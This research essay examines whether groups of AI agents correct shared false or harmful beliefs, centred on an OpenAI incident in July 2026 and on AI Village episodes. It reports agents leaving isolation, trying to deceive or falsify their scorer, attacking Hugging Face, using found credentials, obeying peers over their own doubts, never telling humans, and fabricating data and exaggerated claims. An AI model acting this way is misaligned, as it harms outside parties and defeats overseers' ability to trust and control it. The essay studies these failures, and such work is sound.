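# Whether groups of AI agents correct their own false or harmful beliefs

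## What it means for a group of AI agents to correct a belief

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, with tools, memory and some freedom to choose what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent gets a goal in ordinary language, such as finding a supplier and placing an order, and searches, reads files, runs programs and sends messages until it finishes or gets stuck. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes agents as systems that pursue goals with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser.

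Companies and researchers now run agents in groups, sometimes hundreds at a time. The agents read and act on each other's messages and notes, so one agent's mistake can become an assumption they all share. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group can lack the safety properties of its members and can have dangerous abilities that no single member has. Developers rarely test for this. In August 2026, Anderson could name only two group tests in the safety documents that accompany new models: some basic capability tests for Anthropic's model Opus 5, and a simulated contest between vending businesses.

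### How agents share what they know

An agent can write to one other agent, broadcast to everyone, or leave a file in a shared folder. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares these channels in tests where each agent holds only part of the data. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes systems in which each agent keeps a private memory from systems in which all agents read and write one common store, such as a shared document. A correction has to reach each private memory separately, whereas one edit to a common store changes what every agent reads next. But a bad entry in a common store also misleads every agent that reads it, and fixing the entry doesn't change the conclusions they have already drawn from it.

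Agents also change information when they write it down. A model can take in only so much text at once, so a long-running agent leaves notes to read later and then shortens them. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a project in which 27 agents share a group chat, email and documents. An agent there updates its memory file after 40 actions and summarises the file when it grows too long. Summaries are more likely to keep conclusions than the doubts that came with them. A note such as "the form seems to work, not tested" could become "the form works" days later, and an agent that reads only the later note cannot tell that a caveat was dropped.

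An agent society is a group of many agents that share a space over time and can read and influence each other. One kind is the task team. In Magentic-One, one agent plans and hands out work to others that browse the web, read files, and write or run code. The job ends in an answer that is right or wrong, so the team has a standard to check its work against. Another kind is the simulated town, where agents play characters with routines and relationships. The best-known example, from 2023, had 25 agents, and their beliefs had no consequences outside the program. A third kind is the open forum, such as Moltbook, a social network for agents. Its members have no common job, and an agent that posts there may never return to read the replies.

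In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) offers the reasonable hypothesis that a pressing shared task explains much of the difference between lively agent societies and hollow ones. If so, a result from a forum where agents have no such task is weak evidence about a team with a deadline.

### False beliefs and harmful beliefs

A belief here is a proposition that an agent states and uses to guide its actions, which is how Simon defines the word. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a similar engineering sense, for commitments that a system stores, updates and lets influence its actions. Neither definition implies that a model has convictions.

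*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why the definition is enough. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Whatever went on inside the model, it stated that it had asked Turner and acted as if it had, and this false belief used up the rest of the run.

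A harmful belief is a shared view, value or plan that would hurt people or exceed the agents' permissions if they acted on it, whether or not it contains a factual error. Suppose a team of agents that schedules hospital appointments agrees to shorten the waiting list by cancelling patients who are slow to answer messages. The list would get shorter, but nobody gave the agents permission to do this, and sick people would lose their appointments. Compare this with a false belief. One agent in a purchasing team notes that a supplier quotes prices in euros, when it quotes them in dollars, and the other agents copy the note and pay the wrong amounts. An agent could find that mistake by looking at an invoice. To correct the hospital plan, an agent has to object that it is wrong or off limits, and agents that are good at checking facts may not do so.

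### Correction as a chain

Correcting a belief in a group takes four steps. First, an agent notices that something is wrong. It then tells the holder of the belief, or the group. Next, the holder revises the belief. Finally, the revision spreads, and the agents that copied the belief drop it too.

*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defines two steps in the middle of this chain. A challenge is a reply that disputes whether an earlier message is correct, well supported, clear or acceptable. A repair is the challenged agent's attempt to deal with the complaint by clarifying, giving evidence, correcting itself, or apologising and changing course. The paper also distinguishes being able to write a correction from coming back to write it, which a capable agent may never do.

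Attempts at correction can move a group away from the truth. Kozobarich reports that during a game in the AI Village, one agent announced in the group chat that it was the saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the time-stamped logs, but the group still came to doubt its own records. The agent that had first spotted the admission apologised for amplifying unverified information, even though its original claim was true.

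The share of its errors that a group corrects is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄, where *p*₁ is the chance that some agent notices an error, *p*₂ the chance that it then speaks up, *p*₃ the chance that the holder then revises the belief, and *p*₄ the chance that the revision then reaches all the copies. If each step succeeds half the time, the group corrects about 6% of its errors. If each succeeds 90% of the time, it corrects 66%. But if one step, such as speaking up, succeeds only 10% of the time and the other three succeed 90% of the time, the share falls to 7%, barely better than when every step succeeds half the time. *p*₄ can be low even when each agent is likely to drop the belief. If twenty agents copied it and each independently has a 90% chance of dropping it, all twenty do so only 12% of the time.

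Wang and colleagues studied where correction fails in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Anthropic's model Claude to read and label each run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, and none of the responses removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, which makes that last result less damning. If the agents had fixed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been excluded. The 72% figure is more informative because it means most of these groups had the evidence they needed to catch the mistake.

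Correcting a false fact can leave errors behind if conclusions drawn from it stay in memory. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, and let it store conclusions as it went. When they later corrected a wrong fact but kept the conclusion drawn from it, the assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly. When they also removed the outdated conclusion, it answered 99.6% correctly. Correcting only the fact therefore left more than twenty times as many wrong answers. The study also found that a record of only about half the links between facts and conclusions was enough to find nearly every outdated conclusion. This study tested a single memory, though. In a group of agents, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, a retraction has to reach every derived copy held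 by every agent that read the original, and few systems can guarantee that.

### Coordination, accuracy and authority

A group of agents can coordinate well and still hold false beliefs or act outside the bounds it was given. Groups of agents often look well organised, and Simon, who works in security at Microsoft and earlier studied how people communicate during disasters, warns against taking this as a sign of good judgement. Burglars, for example, can divide the work sensibly and know exactly when a house is empty, but they still have no right to enter it.

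Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 had conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work on shared infrastructure. They also found that the agents were planning at the time around a false belief about how a program would score them. Such conventions are coordination norms, which are shared understandings about who may do what and when. They stop agents from overwriting each other's work, and they can do this well even when the work rests on a mistake.

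*Silo-Bench* shows that agents can coordinate and still fail to reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues split the data for 30 computing problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents, in 1,620 experiments. The agents worked out their own sensible patterns of communication and exchanged information actively, but the best of the three models tested succeeded 36.9% of the time on average. On the hardest problems, no team of 50 or more succeeded. On the easiest, the best model scored 88% for partial credit but only 62% for full success. These were open models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but a count of messages or a tidy division of labour would still not show whether the answer was right.

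An agent can also have every fact right, know whom it is dealing with, and still knowingly do something it has no permission to do. Simon describes this as a conflict between the agent's goal and its limits, which checking cannot resolve.

### Two positions

One view is that more agents means more checking. If each of twenty agents has an independent 10% chance of spotting an error, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them spots it. There is also reason to expect a second agent to catch errors that the first cannot. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that a model openly rejects a wrong claim more often when the claim appears to come from outside than when the identical text appears in the model's own reasoning.

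The opposing view is that agents check what gets in their way but leave shared beliefs alone. Its defenders can argue that copies of one model are not independent, so twenty copies with the same blind spot notice no more than one does. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started a programming project at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic also found that its models understand in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but are not disposed to act on this unprompted. By contrast, agents with conflicting instructions reacted to each other quickly and forcefully when they competed for one server.

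Adding agents to a group may even weaken checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) points to diffusion of responsibility, the human tendency to leave a problem to somebody else when many people could deal with it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) finds that models which do well at reporting misconduct in small teams fail more often in larger ones, mainly because they make claims about the team's work without inspecting all of it. That experiment increased the amount of work one agent had to review, so it shows that a reviewer can be overloaded but leaves open what twenty reviewers would do.

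Simon's account of correction suggests how to distinguish the positions. Correction depends on whether agents *can* check a claim and whether they have a *reason* to. If more agents means more checking, then adding agents should raise the share of errors that are dropped by every agent that held them, with the model, the evidence and the total computing effort held equal. In that case, some challenges should also come from agents whose own work the error does not affect. If agents check only what gets in their way, they should dispute an error that blocks their task but repeat one that is just as easy to check and does not block it.

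Equal effort matters when comparing agents that work together with agents that work separately. Anthropic had 45 agents look for software flaws using a shared forum and peer review. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the 45 agents used about four times as much computation, and about half of the flaws they found were in parts of the code that the separate agents weren't told to search. Within the parts that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. A separate arbiter also made the final decision on each reported flaw, so the total is weak evidence of how well the peers corrected each other.

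### What the evidence can bear

Simulations and controlled experiments let researchers plant a known error and change one condition at a time, so they provide the best evidence about causes. But they are artificial, and Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more in their behavior than the agents in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

Records of deployed systems show what agents do when nobody has scripted the situation, but too many things vary at once to tell easily why they do it. If an agent on a forum ignores its critics, the cause could be the model, its instructions, or a site that never showed it the criticism. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their results as a description of one deployed pipeline, and Kozobarich calls the AI Village closer to a field site than a controlled experiment.

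Incident records cover the cases with the highest stakes but have the most gaps. OpenAI set the dates covered by Wijk and colleagues' investigation, agreed with them on seven questions that left other matters out, and could remove non-public information from the report. Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agents' activity. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Working from the published accounts, Simon found cases of agents confirming each other's claims and cases of agents warning each other, but found no way to count how often agents challenged a wrong claim instead of adopting it.

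## The OpenAI agents that shared a false belief in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several of its models through ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent has to break into a target program, retrieve a secret string called a flag, and submit it. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents at once and meant to isolate them from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They tried to deceive the software that would score them, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

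The fullest outside account comes from Wijk and colleagues, three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The transcripts record the agents' actions and reasoning, including what some of them were thinking while they acted on a shared belief that OpenAI could later show to be false.

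Outsiders can't check the account, because the records remain with OpenAI. The company let the investigators quote the agents' reasoning word for word only thirty times, and it has restricted access to the main model involved. The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries could make the group look more capable, or more innocent, than it was.

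Simon compares this incident with an earlier one that began in May 2026, when OpenAI agents on timed web-research tasks started writing to a dormant German-language programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 self-chosen names and shared answers to their tasks.

### Where the belief came from

Many of the agents in July had tasks that they could not solve as given. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, which had one of these unsolved tasks, founded the board. It concluded that the flaw in its task could not lead to the flag, and posted a request for ideas.

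Within an hour, another agent suggested a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. Later, a different agent got the real flag for its task and found that it matched the one the agent had worked out. This observation confirmed the group's belief about the flags. Within hours, the group also had the correct answers to tasks that nobody could solve.

The agents held these answers back mostly because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in some other way than intended. They inferred this from the paper that introduced the test, which some of them had read. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for success: the agent has to submit the right flag, and a separate AI judge has to decide from the record of the run that the agent really used the intended flaw. The agents called an agent "poisoned" once it had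 seen its worked-out flag, because they expected the scorer to find that moment in the record and disqualify the agent.

The agents had understood the paper correctly, but OpenAI was not running the test as the paper describes it. Wijk and colleagues believe that the transcripts were not checked, and OpenAI confirms that its version of the grader did not check how an agent found the flag. An agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answer it already had.

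The task instructions also told the agents to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. A careful human engineer with the same paper and instructions might well have reached the same conclusion. But neither source described the grader that OpenAI was actually running, so the agents should have had some doubt.

One message on the board did express doubt, citing the paper's rule and adding that a worked-out flag "MAY FAIL" the scorer's test. About ten hours after the board opened, the founder handed its work to a newly arrived agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The founder told this successor that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that it would check how an agent got its flag, and left out the "may". OpenAI does not date the hedged message, so the group did not necessarily become more certain over time. Still, the founder presented the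 belief as fact, with no sign that it rested on a guess about OpenAI's setup.

The successor also skipped a check because of what it read in the handover. The founder reported that the source code of the controller, a part of the test system, had already been inspected, and the successor reasoned that it did not need to look for itself. It relied on testimony, a claim that an agent accepts because another agent made it. This is often sensible, since a group whose members repeat every check gets little done, and it is unclear whether this code would have revealed anything about the scoring. But the successor started from its predecessor's account of the test even though it had days of computing time ahead and good reason to understand the test itself.

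It then became the board's main organiser. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Many of those assignments made sense only if a scorer would read the transcripts. An agent could spend its whole run on such work without questioning that assumption.

Even helpful behavior spread the belief. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the worked-out flags for their tasks, to avoid becoming poisoned. Simon points out that the value of such a warning depends on whether the claim behind it is true. Here the claim was false, even though the warnings looked like a group protecting its members from a mistake.

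Simon says of the result that "the agreement grew without the evidence growing." A peer's confirmation adds evidence if the peer has made its own observation, but in the recorded episodes, the agents that confirmed this belief had not seen a scorer read anything. Even if a hundred agents had each read the paper, they would have had only one source, and it was about a different grader.

### Why no agent could easily test it

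The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended the run. An agent that submitted the flag it had worked out would have passed, but neither it nor the agents still on the board would have found out. Some agents may have done this, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine the final submissions in detail.

The obvious experiment was for one agent to submit its flag and for the others to find out the verdict. Several agents came fairly close to running it by arranging for signals about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended. The early signals showed only that something had read the flag, and a later one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The organisers also wanted to know whether the scorer had passed or failed the volunteer. That information would have freed the agents to submit, but none of the experiments that the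 investigators could follow to the end returned it.

The experiment was also risky for the volunteer, because a malfunction could make it fail its task. An agent in this position would fail if it wrongly assumed that nobody would read its transcript, but it seemed to waste only some effort if it wrongly assumed that somebody would. So an agent could act as if the check existed even when it was far from sure.

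### What the belief cost

The agents put a great deal of effort into work that could not raise their scores. Between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack on Hugging Face on July 11, most of the activity on the board went into finding ways to make the scorer accept answers that the agents already had. OpenAI reports that in many cases agents continued the attack days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they thought the grader would check.

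The belief was also probably a major cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 of the 100 showed an interest in information about the scorer or access to it. An agent could have more than one motive, and 89 also hoped to find solutions or records of earlier runs. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Even so, most of these agents appear to have attacked another company mainly because of a question about scoring that had no bearing on their results.

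Some agents gave up their own runs. The organisers looked for volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left, to try experiments that would inform the others but were likely to crash or end the volunteer's run. Because of the false belief, the volunteers seemed to have little to lose. When one tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the result would save hundreds. The volunteer's reasoning suggests it then agreed, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment. A different agent, which still had a very large budget, worried about throwing away its chance but eventually decided that its prospects were near zero and that giving up the run was rational. If these agents had already worked out their flags, as the word "poisoned" implies, they could have submitted them and passed.

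The belief also gave agents a reason to wait. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Wijk and colleagues think these agents had no chance to submit. According to OpenAI, most agents had the correct flag by then, so many of those that stopped probably had an answer that would have passed.

### Which agents doubted it

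The agents did not all hold the belief, or at least not with equal confidence. OpenAI writes that most agents thought the flag alone was insufficient, so some may not have. Many that accepted the belief reasoned in terms of what the scorer "may" do.

Near the end of its run, the agent that first proposed sending signals about the scorer considered a risky way of interfering with the scoring. It reasoned that a "strict judge" would fail this approach in any case, put the evidence for its worked-out flag at over 90%, and decided to keep things simple. It removed its own experiment minutes before submitting. The agent may have suspected that no strict judge existed, or it may have seen no better option than the flag it had. In either case, it did not treat the belief as a reason to keep trying more elaborate schemes.

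Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI describes an agent telling the board that OpenAI's grader might differ from the published one. The 70,000 messages and files could still contain such a challenge. If no agent challenged the belief, correction failed at its first or second step, because either no agent noticed the difference between the paper and OpenAI's setup, or one noticed and said nothing.

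### The beliefs that the same agents dropped

The group was much better at correcting its beliefs about resets. The agents' isolated computers sometimes crashed and restarted, which erased an agent's recent work and its memory of that work. Some agents also hoped to use a reset to their advantage. So the agents had good reason to want to know what caused resets and when the next would come.

An early theory was that a computer reset when it ran out of memory. The theory lost support as more resets occurred and many agents reported that theirs had happened when little memory was in use. Wijk and colleagues say the agents then realized they needed more data.

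After a larger wave of resets on the evening of July 9, an agent announced that the resets came at regular intervals and told one of the teams to prepare for the next wave. It appears to have predicted that wave for 20:20, less than an hour and a half later. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly debunked it.

The agents also corrected each other's hopes about causing a reset on purpose. One agent agreed to try this on its own computer and promised to report back, but never did. Over the next ten minutes the others grew more worried and posted that the loss was probably permanent, then called it confirmed and told everyone not to repeat the test. The volunteer's transcript ends at that point, so they were right. The group was much more cautious afterwards.

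In other cases, the agent that had made the mistake corrected it. Some agents trying to send signals about the scorer set them off by accident while testing, which made it look as if the scorer had run. They apologised to the board and explained what had happened. This was repair, in the sense used in the previous section, and it came quickly. Each agent knew it had caused the false alarm and could see that the others were confused.

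Eventually an agent built an automatic log to record exactly when resets happened and help decide between explanations of how they worked. The log let the group test its explanations against something the agents did not control. The investigators have the impression that it revealed one minor detail. The agents never managed to build a test of the scorer that could give them the answer they needed.

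Fast, visible feedback plausibly explains the difference. Resets happened to many agents within a few days, and each agent whose computer restarted could compare the theory with what it had just seen. That observation was independent evidence because it did not come from the message that had proposed the theory. By contrast, nobody on the board ever saw a verdict from the scorer.

But the beliefs differed in other ways too. A published paper and the task instructions supported the belief about the scorer, whereas the theories about resets began as guesses, which an agent should give up more readily. Doubting the scorer also seemed to put an agent's result at risk, while doubting the memory theory carried no risk. And by July 10 hundreds of agents were working on projects that would have been pointless if the scorer did not read transcripts. One incident can't show which of these explanations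 is right. An experiment could give several groups the same false claim about scoring, with the same document to support it, and show the verdict on an early submission to only half of them. If feedback makes the difference, the groups that see the verdict should drop the claim and the others should keep it.

Feedback on one prediction did not make the agents more careful with the next. After two more large waves of resets around midnight on July 11, another agent assumed the gap between them would repeat. It warned others that a new wave was coming and persuaded some of them to bring their experiments forward, but no wave arrived at the predicted time. Two days earlier, the group had rejected a similar forecast with equally little evidence behind it. Agents can see that such a forecast is wrong only after its time has passed, and by then those that trusted it have already changed their plans.

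### What the agents policed

The board had no moderators and OpenAI had assigned nobody to lead it, but the agents soon developed coordination norms. An agent that was the "owner" of a file or system had the sole right to change it. Agents used HOLD to ask the others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, and VETO to block a proposed action. Wijk and colleagues counted about 3,800 such coordination messages using automatic text patterns, which they describe as imperfect.

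In one case, a team was sharing a file that belonged to an agent called B. The file disappeared and B did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy and tested that it worked, but hesitated to put it in place because only the owner was allowed to write to the file. D considered whether breaking this rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar emergency, announced a countdown so that anyone could object, and put its copy in place when nobody did. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

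The procedure also did not always give other agents a real chance to object. Another agent posted a riskier proposal to the board and said that it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but left only about 40 seconds for a veto. Nobody replied in time, and the agent went ahead. Agents that read the board every few minutes could not have objected.

Compliance was also uneven. One agent saw that many others were breaking a HOLD but decided to keep to it. Another found that somebody had changed a shared store of code despite its HOLD, and began to reverse the change and post a VETO. OpenAI quotes a complaint that an agent had "ignored our pause requests". In these conflicts, agents noticed a breach and objected to it. Neither account shows them doing as much about the scorer. An agent whose work has just been overwritten can easily see the loss and can often tell who caused it.

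An agent could treat the norms as a substitute for permission. One agent found working credentials for a cloud service and noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using them outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. The other agents had no right to allow this, whether by agreeing or by staying silent.

On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody had intended. Another noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name. An agent coordinating many of the others then began to sign its messages digitally. A digital signature lets readers check that a message comes from whoever holds a particular secret key, so an agent that publishes the matching public key once can later prove that it is the same agent. By the end of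 the day, at least 19 agents had published public keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages.

That is about 0.7% of the roughly 63,000 readable messages from that week, although signing started only on the last day. Several agents checked signatures before they acted. At least one considered checking but did not, and later reported that it had acted on signed authority.

Simon stresses that a signature shows who made a claim but not whether it is true. For a message such as "wait until I have finished", the sender is nearly all that matters, because the owner of a resource can make the others wait by asking. But knowing which agent claimed that the scorer reads transcripts does not make the claim more likely to be true, unless that agent has seen the scorer at work.

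Simon also suggests that stronger authentication could help a false belief spread, because readers may trust a claim more when they know its source. Simon's earlier study of WhatsApp rumors during a kidnapping in Israel provides some support, since it found that people believed an unverified claim more when it seemed to come from an authority. The July incident can't be used to test the idea, because the scorer belief had spread four days before anyone signed a message, and most of the main organisers had stopped running by then.

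Simon also notices that the group wanted some checks and worked against others. Some agents built a way to tell who was speaking, which made cooperation easier. Some tried to falsify the record of their own actions because they thought they would lose their scores if it were accurate. This fits the view that agents check what gets in their way, though, as Simon also notes, the accounts do not show the same agents doing both.

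Simon's comparison of the group to a cult seems too strong. A published paper and explicit instructions supported the agents' belief, and they gave up other beliefs fairly readily when evidence contradicted them. They look more like an office that has misunderstood a client's requirements and can't call the client.

### Objections on ethical grounds

The plan to attack Hugging Face was harmful whether or not the agents' belief about the scorer was true, and the agents often recognised this. Wijk and colleagues found many agents reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and none concluding that it was an intended part of the test.

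On one occasion, an agent dropped a plan after another agent objected. It had found that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and it considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would amount to manipulating a real person, so it asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access. The first agent accepted the veto at once and did not send the email.

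The veto was narrow, since the objector objected to deceiving a person by email but saw no need to stop the intrusion. The agent that had asked identifies the objector in its notes as 38148C, apparently the same agent that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials and opened the way for the attack. The circumstances also favored the objection, because the agent with the doubt asked before acting, used a procedure that the board already had, and gave up only one of several ways to get what it wanted.

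Objections to the attack as a whole had much less effect. OpenAI describes some agents that "walked away", including one that called the intrusion clearly unethical and declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that were on the board during the attack and found that more than 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task but decided to continue, reasoning that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it.

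An instruction from a peer could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do them real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on, although the message contained no new information about whether the action was allowed and its sender had no more authority than the first agent.

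None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of the transcripts for agents that considered raising the alarm, and found between three and six. Even if the search missed nine cases out of ten, fewer than one agent in twenty would have considered doing so. According to the AI analysis of these cases, some agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some turned to the other agents instead. One that saw a private key exposed in some logs called for urgent containment on the message board, where the agent that had exposed the key was presumably a member.

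## How one agent's error becomes a shared belief

In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village spent four days looking for a mailing list that had never existed. They were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written, and o3, an OpenAI model, mentioned a list of 93 people that it had made up. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the Village, o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

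All four agents then tried to recover the missing contacts, and kept searching even though several people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist. AI Digest reports in its timeline of the project that o3 gave SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, for files that were not there. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. After four days the agents accepted that there had never been a list. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The Village ran for about two hours a day then, so the search took up most or all of those four days.

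### How a guess turns into a fact

According to Tekofsky, when o3 couldn't find real data, it often used plausible placeholders and later forgot they were placeholders. AI Digest reports that the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and write them into their own memory files. An agent could then find those statements in its own notes as well as in the group chat.

The agents then produced records that seemed to support the belief: a file with the right name, a history of searches, and several attempts at a reconstruction. Kozobarich describes an incident, possibly the same one, in which agents searched for an imaginary document and interpreted a human correction as gaslighting. Their logs recorded these searches and discussions, which are no evidence that the document existed. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that presents the incident as the moment when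 the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements", and agents that read it may learn the wrong lesson from the mistake.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an error propagating and reproducing. An error propagates when an agent retrieves it from memory and acts on it. It reproduces when the agent then summarises what it did and the error shapes the new summary, so deleting the original entry is no longer enough to remove it.

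Errors can also grow as agents rewrite them. During a project on poverty, the Village agents built a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to the charity Heifer International. Heifer sent a polite rejection, which was probably automated. As Kozobarich recounts, the agents recorded this as "social proof" that the tool was useful and made a note to mention it in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, and that it had cut screening time by 90%.

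Still, not every message spreads. While planning the same event in San Francisco, Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the other agents a picture for their story, and they all ignored it. AI Digest does not know why some information enters the agents' shared memory and some does not. One possible reason is that the agents needed contacts to invite but were not waiting for a picture.

### Why repetition looks like evidence

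Suppose an agent starts with even odds that a mailing list exists. A colleague then reports that it does, and such a report is three times as likely if the list exists as if it doesn't. The agent should multiply its odds by three, which gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the list exists. If five colleagues had each checked independently and reported that it exists, the agent should multiply by three once for each report. The odds would then be 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, which is a 99.6% chance.

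But if four of the five only repeated the first one's message, the agent still has one observation, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. An agent that counts the five reports as independent believes it has a 1 in 244 chance of being wrong, when the real chance is 1 in 4.

Counting copies as evidence also makes the belief harder to give up. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding the list if it exists, and the agent searches five times without success. These failures should divide the odds that the list exists by 2⁵ = 32. An agent that counted the report once goes from 3 to 1 in favor of the list existing to about 11 to 1 against. An agent that counted it five times still thinks the list exists, at odds of nearly 8 to 1. This may partly explain why days of failed searches did so little to convince the agents in the Village.

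Repetition does provide evidence if agents check a claim before they pass it on. Suppose each of the four colleagues makes its own check, and would always repeat the claim if it were true but only half the time if it were false. Each repetition then doubles the odds that the claim is true, and the five messages together justify odds of 48 to 1. So an agent that hears a claim from a colleague needs to know how often that colleague would have rejected it if it were false.

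The messages rarely contain this information. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an invented claim enters other agents' contexts, where they read it as support, repeat it, and make it look more credible to the next agent. The OpenAI agents' belief about the scorer gained confirmations in much the same way. Tekofsky instead attributes the agents' agreement about the contact list to sycophancy. In that case they may never have weighed the evidence, and teaching them to count sources correctly would not help much.

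### Why it matters where an error starts

The standard model of how opinions spread, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, assumes that people repeatedly average the views of those they listen to. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, use it as one of the starting points for studying language models. Let *x*ⱼ(*t*) be agent *j*'s confidence in a claim at round *t*, from 0 to 1. Agent *i*'s next view is then

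*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*),

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that *i* gives to *j*, and the weights that each agent gives out, including to itself, add up to 1.

In a simple example, a coordinator and four workers each update their confidence in a claim every round by taking a weighted average. Each worker gives half the weight to the coordinator and half to itself, while the coordinator gives 80% to itself and 5% to each worker. If the coordinator starts out certain of a false claim and the workers start out certain that it is false, the workers' confidence in it rises to 0.5 after one round and 0.65 after two, and all five agents eventually settle at 0.71. If only one worker starts out certain of the claim, they settle at 0.07. The same error has ten times as much effect when it starts with the coordinator.

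Averaging only dilutes an error, because agents look only at each other's opinions. If one worker checks the claim, finds it false, and refuses to change its mind, the model predicts that it will eventually persuade the others. But if the others have already settled at a confidence of 0.71, halving that confidence takes about 18 rounds, and most projects would be over by then.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested the effect of an agent's position using real language models. They built small teams of agents with six popular software frameworks and planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. All the agents came to rely on the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth. Several teams included an agent assigned to review the work, but this did not reliably stop the error.

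In two of the frameworks, a central agent passes work to worker agents and collects their results. When the error started with the central agent, it reached the whole team, but when it started with a worker, it reached only 16% of the agents in one framework and 10% in the other. A central agent can therefore contain a worker's mistake, but the team has little protection against the central agent's own.

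The near-total spread in the first test is less alarming than it sounds, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. A false claim inserted through ordinary messages rarely affected the finished work, but when they worded the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it spoiled 77% to 100% of the results in five of the frameworks.

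Xie and colleagues also describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the chance that agent *i* holds the error at round *t*. Then

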